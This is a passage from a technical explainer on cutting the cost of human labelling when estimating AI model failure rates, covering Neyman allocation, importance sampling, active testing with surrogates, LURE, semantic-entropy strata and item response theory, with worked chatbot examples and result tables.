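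The remaining choice is how many labels each stratum gets. Write σₕ for the standard deviation of a label in stratum h, which is √(θₕ(1 − θₕ)) when that stratum's failure rate is θₕ. With nₕ labels per stratum, the variance is

W₁²σ₁²/n₁ + W₂²σ₂²/n₂

One extra label in stratum h reduces its term in the variance by about Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ². If that reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label there lowers the total variance. The best allocation therefore makes the reductions equal, so that Wₕσₕ/nₕ is the same in every stratum. This means giving each stratum labels in proportion to Wₕσₕ, its size times its standard deviation, a rule called *Neyman allocation*.

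For the chatbot, σ is 0.0995 among easy answers and 0.458 among hard ones:

easy: 0.8 × 0.0995 = 0.0796
hard: 0.2 × 0.458 = 0.0917

With 400 labels, about 186 go to the easy stratum and 214 to the hard one. This lowers the standard error from 1.26 percentage points under uniform sampling to 0.86. The variance is about 46% as large, so 185 labels split this way would match the precision of 400 uniformly sampled ones. The 400 labels also include about 66 failures to study instead of 27.

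Part of the gain comes from stratifying at all. If the evaluator allocates labels in proportion to each group's size, with 320 for easy answers and 80 for hard ones, the standard error is 1.12 points. This is lower than with uniform sampling because the share of hard answers in the sample no longer varies by chance.

Neyman allocation requires the strata's failure rates, which the evaluator has to guess or estimate from a pilot. Suppose the true rates turn out to be 10% for the "easy" answers and 5% for the "hard" ones, so the overall rate is 9%. The same 186 and 214 labels still give an unbiased estimate, but its variance is about 56% higher than under uniform sampling, because too few labels went to the large "easy" stratum, where failures are more common.

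A compromise between allocation by size and Neyman allocation keeps most of the possible gain and greatly reduces the possible loss. Halfway between the two, with 253 easy and 147 hard labels, the variance is 48% lower than under uniform sampling if the prediction is right and 18% higher if it is wrong. Under Neyman allocation, it is 54% lower or 56% higher. Liu and colleagues hedge more heavily, adding 0.75 to each stratum's predicted standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5 for yes-or-no labels. In the chatbot's case, that rule would give the hard stratum only 105 labels.

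An allocation that suits the overall rate may not suit a particular failure mode. If all 80 easy failures consist of outdated opening hours, the standard error for the rate of that failure is 0.45 points under uniform sampling and 0.58 under Neyman allocation. The 186 easy labels also have a 15% chance of including no failures, which would make the usual confidence interval too narrow.

Finding more failures doesn't guarantee a better estimate either. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) compared seven sampling schemes on DistilBERT, a small language model used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With 200 labels, stratifying by the model's confidence found about 79 errors in one set of reviews, while uniform sampling found about 22. But stratifying by confidence often gave worse estimates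 of the model's accuracy, probably because it left too few labels for the confident predictions, which made up most of the pool.

### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

Two strata are a crude summary if the evaluator has a separate prediction for every answer. *Importance sampling* lets each case have its own chance of selection. On each draw, case i comes up with probability qᵢ, and the evaluator divides its label by that probability:

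θ̂ = (1/n) × (sum over the n draws of yᵢ / (N qᵢ))

A single draw gives the value yᵢ/(N qᵢ) with probability qᵢ, so its average value is the sum of qᵢ × yᵢ/(N qᵢ) over the whole pool. The qᵢ cancels, leaving the sum of yᵢ/N, which is θ. The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as the evaluator knows the selection probabilities and every case has some chance of selection.

Stratified estimates follow the same principle. Under Neyman allocation, each label in the easy stratum represents 8,000/186 = 43 answers, and each label in the hard stratum represents about 9. A typical sample contains roughly 2 easy failures and 64 hard ones, which scale up to about 80 and 600.

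Weights like these can also correct bias in training data, as Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford showed in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2009). They described controlling the variance as the biggest challenge. For example, suppose the chatbot's evaluator trusts the predictions so much that they give each easy answer only a hundredth of its chance under uniform sampling. Any easy answer selected then has a weight of 100, so a single failure among them adds 100/400, or 25 percentage points, to the estimate.

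About 97% of samples contain no easy failure, and their estimates centre on 6.0%. In the other 3%, easy failures raise the estimate by 25 points or more. The average over all samples is still exactly 6.8%, but that helps little when an evaluator draws only one. The evaluator would also see little sign of the problem in the usual sample, because its easy answers (about three, each with a weight of 100) are all acceptable and so add nothing to the estimate.

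Evaluators can limit how far a single failure moves the estimate by giving every case a minimum chance of being selected. Kossen and colleagues set this minimum at 0.2 times the uniform probability, which caps weights at about 5. With 400 labels, one failure can then move the estimate by at most about 1.25 percentage points.

Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, worked out which probabilities minimise the variance. They used a slightly different estimate, which divides by the sum of the weights:

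θ̂ = (sum of yᵢ/qᵢ) / (sum of 1/qᵢ)

This has a small bias, but the bias shrinks faster than the standard error as the sample grows. The variance depends on how far each label is likely to be from the overall rate θ, and the ideal qᵢ is proportional to the square root of the expected squared distance. If case i fails with probability pᵢ, that expected squared distance is

pᵢ(1 − θ)² + (1 − pᵢ)θ² = (1 − 2θ)pᵢ + θ²

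so qᵢ should be proportional to √((1 − 2θ)pᵢ + θ²). In the chatbot's case, this makes a hard answer about 4.5 times as likely to be selected as an easy one. Even an answer that is certain to be acceptable gets some chance, because its weight counts in the denominator.

Nobody knows pᵢ or θ in advance, so Sawade and colleagues substituted the target model's own probabilities. They tested a spam filter on emails that had arrived after its training data, where its error rate was 2.45%. Labelling 70 emails chosen this way estimated the error rate about as accurately as labelling 200 random ones. The method also worked on handwritten digits, but it did worse than random sampling when the target model was a naive Bayes classifier. This simple model makes some of its mistakes with extreme confidence, so the method rarely selects them for labelling.

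### Active testing with a surrogate model

Kossen and colleagues addressed this problem with a *surrogate model*, a separate model that predicts what the correct labels will be. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train the surrogate, typically on the target model's training data.
2. Use it to give every unlabelled case a score. The rule for computing the score is the *acquisition function*.
3. Draw one case at random, with probability proportional to its score and subject to the floor.
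4. Have a person label it, and record the label together with the probability of selection.
5. Retrain the surrogate with the new label if that is affordable, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The final estimate is a weighted average of the labels. The surrogate affects only which cases people label and how noisy the estimate is.

A surrogate is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the target. In one experiment, Kossen and colleagues trained a neural network on only 250 clothing photos and then estimated its loss. Choosing cases by the network's own uncertainty gave worse estimates than uniform sampling. The best surrogate they tried was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and needs less compute. In another experiment, an ensemble of five small networks worked better than a single larger one.

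Their acquisition function is the expected loss, which for yes-or-no failures is simply pᵢ, the predicted chance of failure. This is intuitive, but it is a poor choice for that kind of label. A single weighted draw has variance

(sum over the pool of pᵢ/(N²qᵢ)) − θ²

If qᵢ is proportional to pᵢ and the predictions are accurate, the sum equals θ, so the variance is θ − θ² = θ(1 − θ), the same as under uniform sampling. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends making qᵢ proportional to the square root of the expected squared loss, which is √pᵢ for yes-or-no failures.

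The table compares the methods on the chatbot's answers. In the last column, the evaluator still expects failure rates of 1% and 30%, but the true rates are 10% and 5%. Standard errors are in percentage points and ignore the small correction for a finite pool.

| Method, with 400 labels | Easy / hard labels | Standard error if predictions are right | Standard error if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
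| Uniform random sampling | 320 / 80 | 1.26 | 1.43 |
| Strata, by size | 320 / 80 | 1.12 | 1.43 |
| Strata, Neyman allocation | 186 / 214 | 0.86 | 1.78 |
| Weighted draws, by p | 47 / 353 | 1.26 | 3.67 |
| Weighted draws, by √p | 169 / 231 | 0.88 | 1.92 |
| Weighted draws, by √((1 − 2θ)p + θ²) | 189 / 211 | 0.97 | 1.77 |

Sampling by p is no better than uniform sampling when the predictions are right, and it is by far the worst method when they are wrong. With Kossen and colleagues' floor, it has about a fifth less variance than uniform sampling when the predictions are right. With only two groups, Neyman allocation is at least as good as any weighted scheme and easier to explain. Weighted draws are more useful when predictions vary widely from case to case.

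### The LURE weights

The simple importance sampling formula assumes that the same case can be drawn more than once. Labelling the same answer twice is wasteful, especially in a small pool. When Kossen and colleagues ran Sawade's method on a pool of 45 cases, it made nearly ten times as many draws as there were cases. Removing each case after labelling it avoids repeats but changes the probabilities on every later draw.

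Farquhar and colleagues solved this with the *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE. Suppose the evaluator is about to make draw m and has already labelled m − 1 cases. An unbiased estimate of the failure rate at this point is

aₘ = yₘ/(N qₘ) + (failures already found)/N

where qₘ is the probability of selecting the case that came up on that draw. The first term estimates how many failures remain among the unlabelled cases, as a share of the pool, and the second adds those already found.

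Averaging a₁ to aₙ would be unbiased too, but it would give too much weight to the early labels, because the first label counts again in every later aₘ. If the evaluator labelled the whole pool by uniform sampling, the first label would have a weight of nearly 2 and the last a weight of nearly 0. LURE corrects this by giving the later aₘ more weight in the average. Collecting the terms for each label gives

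θ̂ = (v₁y₁ + v₂y₂ + … + vₙyₙ) / n

vₘ = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

Just before draw m, N − m + 1 cases are unlabelled, so uniform sampling would select each with probability 1/(N − m + 1). The fraction 1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) is this probability divided by the actual probability, qₘ. It is 1 under uniform sampling, 5 for a case with a fifth of the uniform probability and 0.25 for a case with four times that probability. Subtracting 1 gives the correction for uneven selection. This correction averages 0 on every draw, so early and late labels have the same average weight.

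The factor (N − n)/(N − m) scales that correction. It is smallest for the first draw and rises to 1 for the last. Without it, the estimate would be biased, because each draw would measure the failure rate only among the cases still unlabelled. The factor also shrinks the corrections as the evaluator labels more of the pool. Once the whole pool is labelled, every weight is 1 and the estimate equals the true failure rate.

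A pool of three answers is small enough to check by hand. Suppose answer A is a failure and answers B and C are fine. The evaluator labels two of the three, and A is always twice as likely to be selected as either of the others.

- With probability 1/2, A comes first. Its weight is 1 + ½ × (2/3 − 1) = 0.833, and the estimate is 0.833/2 = 41.7%.
- With probability 1/3, A comes second. Its weight is 1 + (3/4 − 1) = 0.75, and the estimate is 37.5%.
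- With probability 1/6, the evaluator labels only B and C, and the estimate is 0%.

The average is 0.5 × 41.7% + 0.333 × 37.5% = 33.3%, the true rate. An unweighted average of the labels would give 50%, 50% and 0% in the three cases, for an average of 0.5 × 50% + 0.333 × 50% = 41.7%.

The probabilities can depend on all the labels so far, so the evaluator can change the scores as results come in. But every unlabelled case must keep some chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues showed that if the evaluator rules some cases out, the estimate is too low by the amount those cases contribute. Excluding the chatbot's easy answers would miss their 80 failures and give an average estimate of 6.0%.

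Kossen and colleagues tested the full method on image classifiers, with pools of 1,000 images. Active testing matched the precision of uniform sampling with about a quarter of the labels on two datasets and about half on a harder one with 100 classes. They measured precision by the median squared error over repeated runs, which doesn't depend on how large the worst errors are. Since occasional large errors are the main danger of weighting, the savings could be smaller if precision were measured by mean squared error.

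Ashouritaklimi and colleagues later found that uniform sampling beat LURE on two image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. They reduced LURE's variance by subtracting automatic predictions of the loss and adding back their known average over the pool, a technique related to correcting an AI judge with human labels. They also derived confidence intervals for LURE, which earlier work had either omitted or calculated without a guarantee. These intervals are reliable only for large samples, so they may be inaccurate for an evaluator with few labels.

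### Predicting the missing labels

An evaluator with a good surrogate might wonder why the estimate should use only the labelled cases. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, proposed using human labels to improve the surrogate and then averaging its predictions over the whole pool:

θ̂ = (p̂₁ + p̂₂ + … + p̂_N) / N

where p̂ᵢ is the surrogate's final estimate of the chance that case i is a failure. There are no weights, so a single surprising label can't make the estimate jump. Each new label can improve the predictions for every case, whereas a LURE weight stays fixed even if the surrogate later turns out to have been wrong. The evaluator can also pick cases without any randomness. The 2022 paper's acquisition function favours cases where more labels would reduce the surrogate's uncertainty and where the loss is likely to matter to the total.

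The drawback is that any systematic error in the surrogate biases the estimate. Suppose it predicts failure rates of 2% for the easy answers and 20% for the hard ones. The estimate is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%, which is 1.2 points too low. Weighted draws by √p with the same surrogate give an unbiased estimate, with a standard error of about 1.8 points for 100 labels and 0.9 for 400. If the surrogate doesn't improve as labels arrive, the surrogate's estimate has the lower mean squared error up to about 240 labels, and the weighted estimate has the lower error after that.

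In the paper's hardest test, the researchers trained a classifier on 2,000 handwritten digits with all the sevens removed, then estimated its loss on 60,000 digits that included sevens. Active surrogate estimation was more accurate than both LURE and uniform sampling. The researchers retrained the surrogate as new labels came in, and the acquisition function selected mostly sevens at first, then other digits. Without this retraining, both active methods performed poorly.

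On three other image datasets, where the test images resembled the training data, a fixed surrogate that used no test labels gave better estimates than LURE did with up to 50 test labels. This advantage depends on the test data being similar to the surrogate's training data, which an evaluator can't check without test labels.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that the surrogate's bias persisted as labels accumulated. Active surrogate estimation sometimes had the lowest error with very few labels, but their corrected version of LURE overtook it as more were added. Active surrogate estimation did much better on one dataset of numerical measurements when a random forest replaced a simple linear surrogate, but on an image dataset it did far worse with the random forest than uniform sampling did. The method also provides no valid confidence interval without further assumptions about the surrogate.

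The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how good the surrogate is and whether it can keep learning. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) chose LURE in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, where their surrogate needed little compute and was never retrained. With LURE, the surrogate's mistakes would affect only which cases were selected and how they were weighted.

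## How many labels has active selection saved on language models?

In published tests on language models, active selection has typically saved between a tenth and a third of the labels. Kossen and colleagues saved half to three-quarters on image classifiers. In some tests, active selection did worse than uniform random sampling, often when a weak surrogate was used to predict a stronger model's mistakes.

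### A small surrogate that never learns

Retraining a surrogate as labels arrive takes little compute for a small image classifier but a lot for a large language model. Berrada and colleagues instead used an existing language model as the surrogate, without any training, and put solved examples in its prompt (50 for most tasks).

Most of their targets were versions of Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. They tested the targets on four kinds of text classification and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They estimated the average *log loss*, which is −ln t for a single case, where t is the probability that the target assigned to the correct label. The loss is 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

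The surrogate's probabilities serve as a guess at the correct label. If s(c) and t(c) are the probabilities that the surrogate and the target give to label c, the score for a case is its expected loss:

score = sum over labels of s(c) × (−ln t(c))

Suppose the target assigns a 95% probability to a film review being positive. If the surrogate assigns 80%, the score is 0.64. If the surrogate assigns 99%, the score is 0.08, so the method is about eight times less likely to select that review. LURE then corrects for the uneven selection.

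The table shows the change in squared error relative to uniform sampling when both methods used 200 labels. All the targets had solved examples in their prompts. A 30% reduction in squared error is equivalent to saving roughly 30% of the labels.

| Task | Target | Surrogate: Llama 2 7B | Surrogate: Llama 2 70B | Surrogate: Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Llama 2 7B | −6% | −25% | −19% |
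| Financial news | Llama 2 7B | −33% | −68% | −44% |
| Opinion or fact | Llama 2 7B | −29% | −66% | −43% |
| Hate speech | Llama 2 7B | −13% | −38% | −28% |
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | −4% | −54% | −50% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Llama 2 70B | −16% | +126% | 0% |
| Financial news | Llama 2 70B | −45% | −52% | −47% |
| Opinion or fact | Llama 2 70B | +20% | −20% | −12% |
| Hate speech | Llama 2 70B | +18% | +5% | −7% |
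| MMLU | Llama 2 70B | +31% | +12% | −7% |

The median reduction was 33% for the smaller target and only 7% for the larger one. Active selection beat uniform sampling in all 15 tests of the smaller model, but did worse in six of the 15 tests of the larger one. On the opinion task, the 7B surrogate's scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the 70B model's actual losses. When the 70B model predicted the 7B model's losses, the correlation was 0.80. This is discouraging for evaluators, who will usually want a surrogate smaller and cheaper than the model they are testing.

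Other things matter besides the surrogate's size. Google's Gemma 3 4B was a better surrogate for the 70B model than the larger Llama 2 7B on four of the five tasks. Berrada and colleagues suggest that taking the surrogate from a different model family helps, which fits the earlier finding that a surrogate should make different mistakes from the target. The surrogate still has to be competent at the task. A 1B version of Gemma, which answered MMLU questions about as well as random guessing, gave no advantage over uniform sampling.

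The researchers also tried selecting cases by the surrogate's own uncertainty, so that they had to run the target only on the selected cases. This worked well with the 7B model as the surrogate and the 70B model as the target. It could be useful for agents, where running the target costs more than judging its output.

Active surrogate estimation averages the surrogate's predictions over the whole pool. The surrogate was fixed in this setup, so more labels did not change the estimate. The method did well on hate speech with the 70B target but was otherwise much less accurate than LURE.

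### Estimating the error from a single run

An evaluator who runs active testing once gets one estimate and can't observe how much it would vary over repeated runs. Berrada and colleagues therefore use a bootstrap. They resample the results of the run, recompute the estimate 1,000 times and use the spread to estimate the mean squared error.

In a comparison with 100 actual runs, the bootstrap was often inaccurate with fewer than 100 labels. With 100 or more, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean squared error about 94% of the time in most of the experiments. These intervals describe the size of the estimate's error, so they are not confidence intervals for the model's loss.

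The bootstrap has no theoretical guarantee, and it failed in some of the experiments. It can only reuse labels the evaluator already has, so it can't account for a rare, heavily weighted failure that the run missed. For the chatbot evaluator who gave each easy answer a hundredth of its usual chance of selection, a bootstrap would usually put the standard error at about 0.5 percentage points, when it is really 4.5. Setting a minimum selection probability before the run gives better protection than a bootstrap.

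### Wrong labels

The worst result in the table, a 126% increase in error on SST-2, came largely from wrong labels in the dataset. Berrada and colleagues examined the 45 reviews, out of a pool of 10,000, on which the 70B model's loss was above 5, meaning that it gave the recorded label less than a 0.7% chance. Of those 45 labels, 75% were wrong. Of the 136 reviews with a loss above 3, 67% had wrong labels. Removing the 45 reviews reduced the increase in error, and removing all 136 eliminated it.

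These few wrong labels matter because log loss has no upper limit. The mislabelled reviews among the 136 were less than 1% of the pool but accounted for at least 18% of the model's measured loss.

A strong surrogate can make the problem worse. Suppose a plainly positive review is labeled negative. The surrogate and the target both confidently predict positive, so the review gets a very low score. The method rarely selects it, but gives it a large weight when it does. In these experiments, the minimum selection probability was a tenth of the uniform one, which allows weights of about 10. With 200 labels, one such review with a loss of 5 adds 0.25 to the estimate at that weight, more than the model's entire average loss of 0.18. The 7B surrogate did better than uniform sampling here, probably because it was less confident about these reviews and so gave them a higher chance of selection.

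Evaluators who already have the labels face a different risk. They may want to run an expensive model on only a small subset of cases, and one way to choose that subset is to favour cases where the surrogate disagrees with the label, but this also favours mislabelled cases.

Judging answers as "failed" or "acceptable" limits the loss on each answer, but uneven weights still magnify labeling mistakes. If the chatbot's evaluator uses Neyman allocation, each easy label represents 43 answers, so one mistaken "failed" raises the estimated failure rate by 0.43 percentage points, compared with 0.25 under uniform sampling. Test labels need to be especially accurate in any case, which is partly why they are so expensive (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026, *Select, Label, Evaluate*).

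Rechecking only the surprising failures makes the model look better than it is, because it corrects false alarms but leaves missed failures in place. Removing every case with a high loss has a similar effect, since about a third of the 136 reviews had correct labels and the model really was wrong on them. A fairer check is to have someone review a random share of the heavily weighted labels, including the "acceptable" ones.

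### Generated answers and semantic entropy

A classifier gives a probability for each of a few labels, but a chatbot can phrase one answer in many ways. Liu and colleagues tried to extend LURE to generated answers by averaging the surrogate's uncertainty over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in its reply. This did no better than uniform sampling on four benchmarks.

One problem is that uncertainty about tokens mixes up wording and meaning. A surrogate may hesitate between "You'll get your money back within five days" and "Refunds take up to five days", although it is sure of the answer. *Semantic entropy* measures only the uncertainty about meaning. The surrogate answers the same question several times, and the evaluator groups the answers that mean the same thing. If P(g) is the share of the probability that falls in group g, then

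semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of P(g) × ln P(g))

Suppose the surrogate answers a refund question ten times. If all ten replies say five days in different words, there is one group and the entropy is 0. If six say five days, three say 14 days and one says there are no refunds, the entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

With ten answers that all mean different things, it would be 2.30.

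LURE with semantic entropy also failed to beat uniform sampling. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which are largest for questions that are easy for the surrogate, including some that are hard for the target. Better uncertainty scores don't remove the problem, because a surrogate can be consistently wrong, or consistently right about something the target gets wrong.

They therefore used semantic entropy to define strata. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest are split into four of equal size. Within each stratum, the method averages the share of answers that fall in the largest group (0.6 in the refund example). It uses this average as a proxy for the target's success rate and calculates a standard deviation from it for an approximate Neyman allocation.

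The method adds 0.75 to each predicted standard deviation, so the totals range only from 0.75 to 1.25, and no label can have more than about 1.7 times the weight of another. This limits the damage a misleading surrogate can do. LURE users could get some of the same protection by raising the minimum selection probability.

With 70 labels, stratification reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. The next table shows how many labels each method needed to reach the same precision.

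| Benchmark | Surrogate and target | Uniform sampling | Stratified | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | Qwen 3.5 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | Qwen 3.5 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | Qwen 3 VL 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

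The average saving is 22.9%. For a chatbot evaluation with 400 labels, that would be about 92 labels, or nearly eight hours of work at five minutes per label. To achieve this, the surrogate would have to answer all 10,000 questions ten times.

A better allocation of labels would hardly increase the savings. In a detailed test on MMLU-Redux, the method's mean squared error was 16% lower than uniform sampling's, averaged over five budgets. An ideal allocation, based on the target's true variances, which an evaluator wouldn't know, made the error 17% lower than uniform sampling's. Allocating labels to the strata in proportion to their size made it 9% lower. To save many more labels, the evaluator would need a surrogate that separates easy questions from hard ones more sharply.

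The simulations were noisy enough that small differences in these results aren't meaningful. With 100 labels, the method appeared to beat the ideal allocation by five percentage points, which should be impossible apart from rounding.

All four benchmarks have answer keys, so any savings in human grading are inferred. Liu and colleagues chose such benchmarks to keep grading errors out of the comparison. Grouping answers by meaning only requires checking whether the final answers match here, but with a chatbot's free text, a person or a program would have to decide which replies mean the same thing.

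Human raters also make mistakes that the surrogate can't predict. Suppose they wrongly reject 3% of the chatbot's acceptable answers. Even the best allocation between easy and hard answers would then reduce the variance by only about 28%, compared with 54% if the raters made no mistakes. The false rejections make the easy answers' labels noisier, so the evaluator can't save as many labels there.

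### Other selection methods, and a test on code

Two other methods try to predict which generated answers will fail. *Active Testing of Large Language Model via Multi-Stage Sampling* (2024) introduced AcTracer, which uses the target model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes while processing an input. AcTracer also tries to choose a sample on which the model's confidence matches its confidence across the pool. Liu and colleagues object that companies usually don't expose hidden states to outside users, and that matching on confidence doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate. For example, if a chatbot is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, a sample can match the pool's confidence perfectly and still contain too few failures.

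*Generative Active Testing* (2026) turns each question into a statement that a surrogate classifies as true or false. "Which vitamin prevents scurvy?" might become "Vitamin C prevents scurvy". The method uses the surrogate's uncertainty about the single word "true" or "false" to select questions, and LURE corrects for that selection. This avoids measuring uncertainty over a long reply. But as Liu and colleagues point out, judging a statement is a different task from writing an answer. A target could correctly classify the statement as true and still write a reply with a dangerous error.

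*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) is the broadest comparison of methods. It covers 17 models that classify code, for example by whether it contains a security vulnerability. It compares uniform sampling with combinations of 12 selection methods and seven ways of predicting risk. Several of the established methods did no better than uniform sampling at estimating accuracy.

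The two most accurate methods used strata. One of them, k-center sampling, orders the cases by predicted risk, picks points spread as far apart as possible, forms strata by assigning each case to its nearest point, and samples at random from each stratum. The table gives the typical error in the estimated accuracy with 200 labels. For k-center sampling, this figure is the median over the seven risk scores.

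| Task | Uniform sampling | K-center strata | Approximate label saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate code | 2.5 points | 2.1 points | 29% |
| Finding technical debt | 3.4 points | 2.8 points | 32% |
| Finding vulnerabilities | 3.4 points | 3.2 points | 11% |

These savings are similar to those on generated answers, even though the tasks and models are different. Methods that weighted each case individually were much less predictable. One had an error of 1.9 points on duplicate code with one risk score and 34.9 points with another, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible labels. Many cases probably scored near zero because the models were confident, so any mistakes among those cases received very large weights. An evaluator could not reliably tell in advance which risk score would give the smaller error.

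Research on active learning gives another reason for modest expectations, although it concerns training. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues trained hate-speech classifiers on German TikTok comments. None of the four active learning strategies they tried was reliably better than random choice. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2026), a survey of language-technology researchers, found that uncertain savings were still one of the main obstacles to using active learning, as in a similar survey more than 15 years earlier.

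Hakimi and colleagues had already narrowed their pool from 278,000 comments to 26,000 about immigration. Filtering like this can also limit how many labels active selection saves in testing. If the chatbot's evaluator looks only at the 2,000 hard answers, and all of them have a predicted failure rate of 30%, the predictions give no basis for choosing which ones to label.

### Reusing a chosen set for another model

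A company that has paid experts to write rubrics or reference answers for 400 selected questions will want to use them again for the next chatbot. But it selected those questions to expose the old chatbot's failures, so using them to compare the two chatbots would be unfair to the old one.

Suppose the company used Neyman allocation, with 186 easy questions and 214 hard ones. Suppose also that the new chatbot fails on 10% of the easy questions and 5% of the hard ones, compared with 1% and 30% for the old one. The new chatbot's true failure rate is higher than the old one's, at 9.0% compared with 6.8%. But a plain average over the 400 questions would give about 7.3% for the new chatbot and 16.5% for the old one, making the new one seem far better.

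Weighting by the stored selection probabilities removes this bias. In the importance sampling formula, the probabilities cancel out no matter what the evaluator measures, so the same weights work for another model or metric. For a stratified sample, the company needs to keep each question's stratum and the size of each stratum. For LURE, it needs the order of the draws and the probability of each. With the right weights, the estimates for the two chatbots will average 6.8% and 9.0%.

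The weights don't restore the precision, though. The new chatbot's estimate has a standard error of 1.78 percentage points, compared with 1.43 for a uniform sample of the same size. The 2.2-point difference between the chatbots is therefore too small to establish with these 400 questions.

Before reusing a set, an evaluator can calculate its *effective sample size*:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

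This is roughly the number of uniformly sampled cases that would give the same precision for a metric unrelated to the original selection, such as whether replies are polite. For the 400 questions chosen by Neyman allocation, it is about 276. It would be only about 73 if the company had chosen them in proportion to their predicted chance of failure. It is about 357 for the compromise halfway between Neyman allocation and allocation by size, which is a good reason to prefer the compromise for a set the company plans to reuse.

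Estimates for subgroups can lose more precision. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 questions are in Spanish, and 450 of those are easy. A uniform sample of 400 would include about 20 Spanish questions. The Neyman sample would include about 16, with an effective sample size of 13. The weighted estimate for Spanish questions is still right on average, but it is too noisy to be very useful.

Reuse works better when the models fail on similar questions. Berrada and colleagues tested something close to this by using a surrogate's losses on labelled data to choose a subset for evaluating a different model. The subset gave more accurate estimates than a uniformly sampled one on three of four datasets, and about as accurate on the fourth. But a chatbot with a new search tool or a different refund policy may fail on questions its predecessor answered correctly.

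Weighting can't fix some problems. If the company gave some questions no chance of selection, the set can't show how the new chatbot handles them. The old probabilities describe the old pool, so they can't account for customers who start asking about a new product. And if developers study the roughly 66 failures in the original sample and fix those particular cases, the new chatbot will do better on the set than on the rest of the pool. The company then needs a fresh sample that the developers haven't seen.

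## Can results from earlier models reduce the labels a new model needs?

A company that tests one chatbot after another builds a record of which questions each got wrong. Different models tend to fail on the same questions, so this record helps predict how the next one will do. If 30 earlier chatbots all answered a question about opening hours correctly, the new one probably will too. An evaluator can therefore test the new chatbot on a few well-chosen questions and predict its results on the rest.

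Researchers have mostly developed this idea on benchmarks with answer keys, where it reduces the cost of running the model. Whether it also reduces the number of expert labels needed depends on what the records from earlier models contain.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The usual tool is *item response theory* (IRT), which exam designers use for tests such as the SAT. It gives each model an ability and each question, or item, a difficulty and a discrimination. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model gets an item right is

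P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − b)))

where s is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. (Ability is usually written θ, but s avoids confusion with the failure rate.) A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Discrimination controls how quickly that chance rises with ability. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 82% of the time if a is 1.5, but only 62% of the time if a is 0.5.

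Evaluators estimate a and b for every item by fitting this formula to a table of past results. They then hold those values fixed, run the new model on a few items and find the ability that best explains its results.

Some items help much more than others. The *Fisher information* that an item gives about ability is

I = a² × P(1 − P)

and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Suppose the new model has an ability of 1 and all items have a discrimination of 1.5. For an item of difficulty 1, P is 0.5, so the information is 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.5625. For an item of difficulty −2, P is 0.989 and the information is only 0.0245, because the model almost always gets it right. The harder item is about 23 times as informative. Twenty like it would give a standard error of 0.3, while the same precision from the easy items would take about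 460.

*Computerised adaptive testing* uses this formula to pick each item in turn. Suppose the items have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the evaluator initially assumes that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The item of difficulty 0 is the most informative, so it goes first. If the model gets it right, the estimated ability rises to about 0.5, and the item of difficulty 1 becomes the most informative remaining item. Another right answer raises the estimate to 1.0 and leads to the item of difficulty 2, while a wrong answer lowers it to 0.25 and leads to the item of difficulty −1.

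The test estimates ability, which the evaluator then has to convert into a failure rate. One way is to add the observed failures to those the formula predicts on the remaining items, then divide by the pool size. Like active surrogate estimation, this method is biased if the predictions are systematically wrong.

### From 14,000 questions to 100

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) popularized the approach, using the same fixed set of items for all models. For MMLU, they fitted an IRT model with several kinds of ability to the results of 395 language models, then grouped the roughly 14,000 questions into 100 clusters with similar parameters. A new model answers one question from each cluster. Its estimated score combines a weighted average of those answers with IRT predictions for the remaining questions. The estimate was off by about 2 percentage points on average,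 including for models newer than those in the training data.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) introduce Fluid Benchmarking, which picks items adaptively instead. They fitted the two-parameter formula to the results of 102 models on each of six benchmarks, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during each model's training. To see whether the scores measured a general skill, they checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests similar abilities. They also measured how much the scores varied from one point in training to the next.

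| Method, with 50 items | Average error in predicted rank | Noise between training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain accuracy | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 8.8 | 6.5 |

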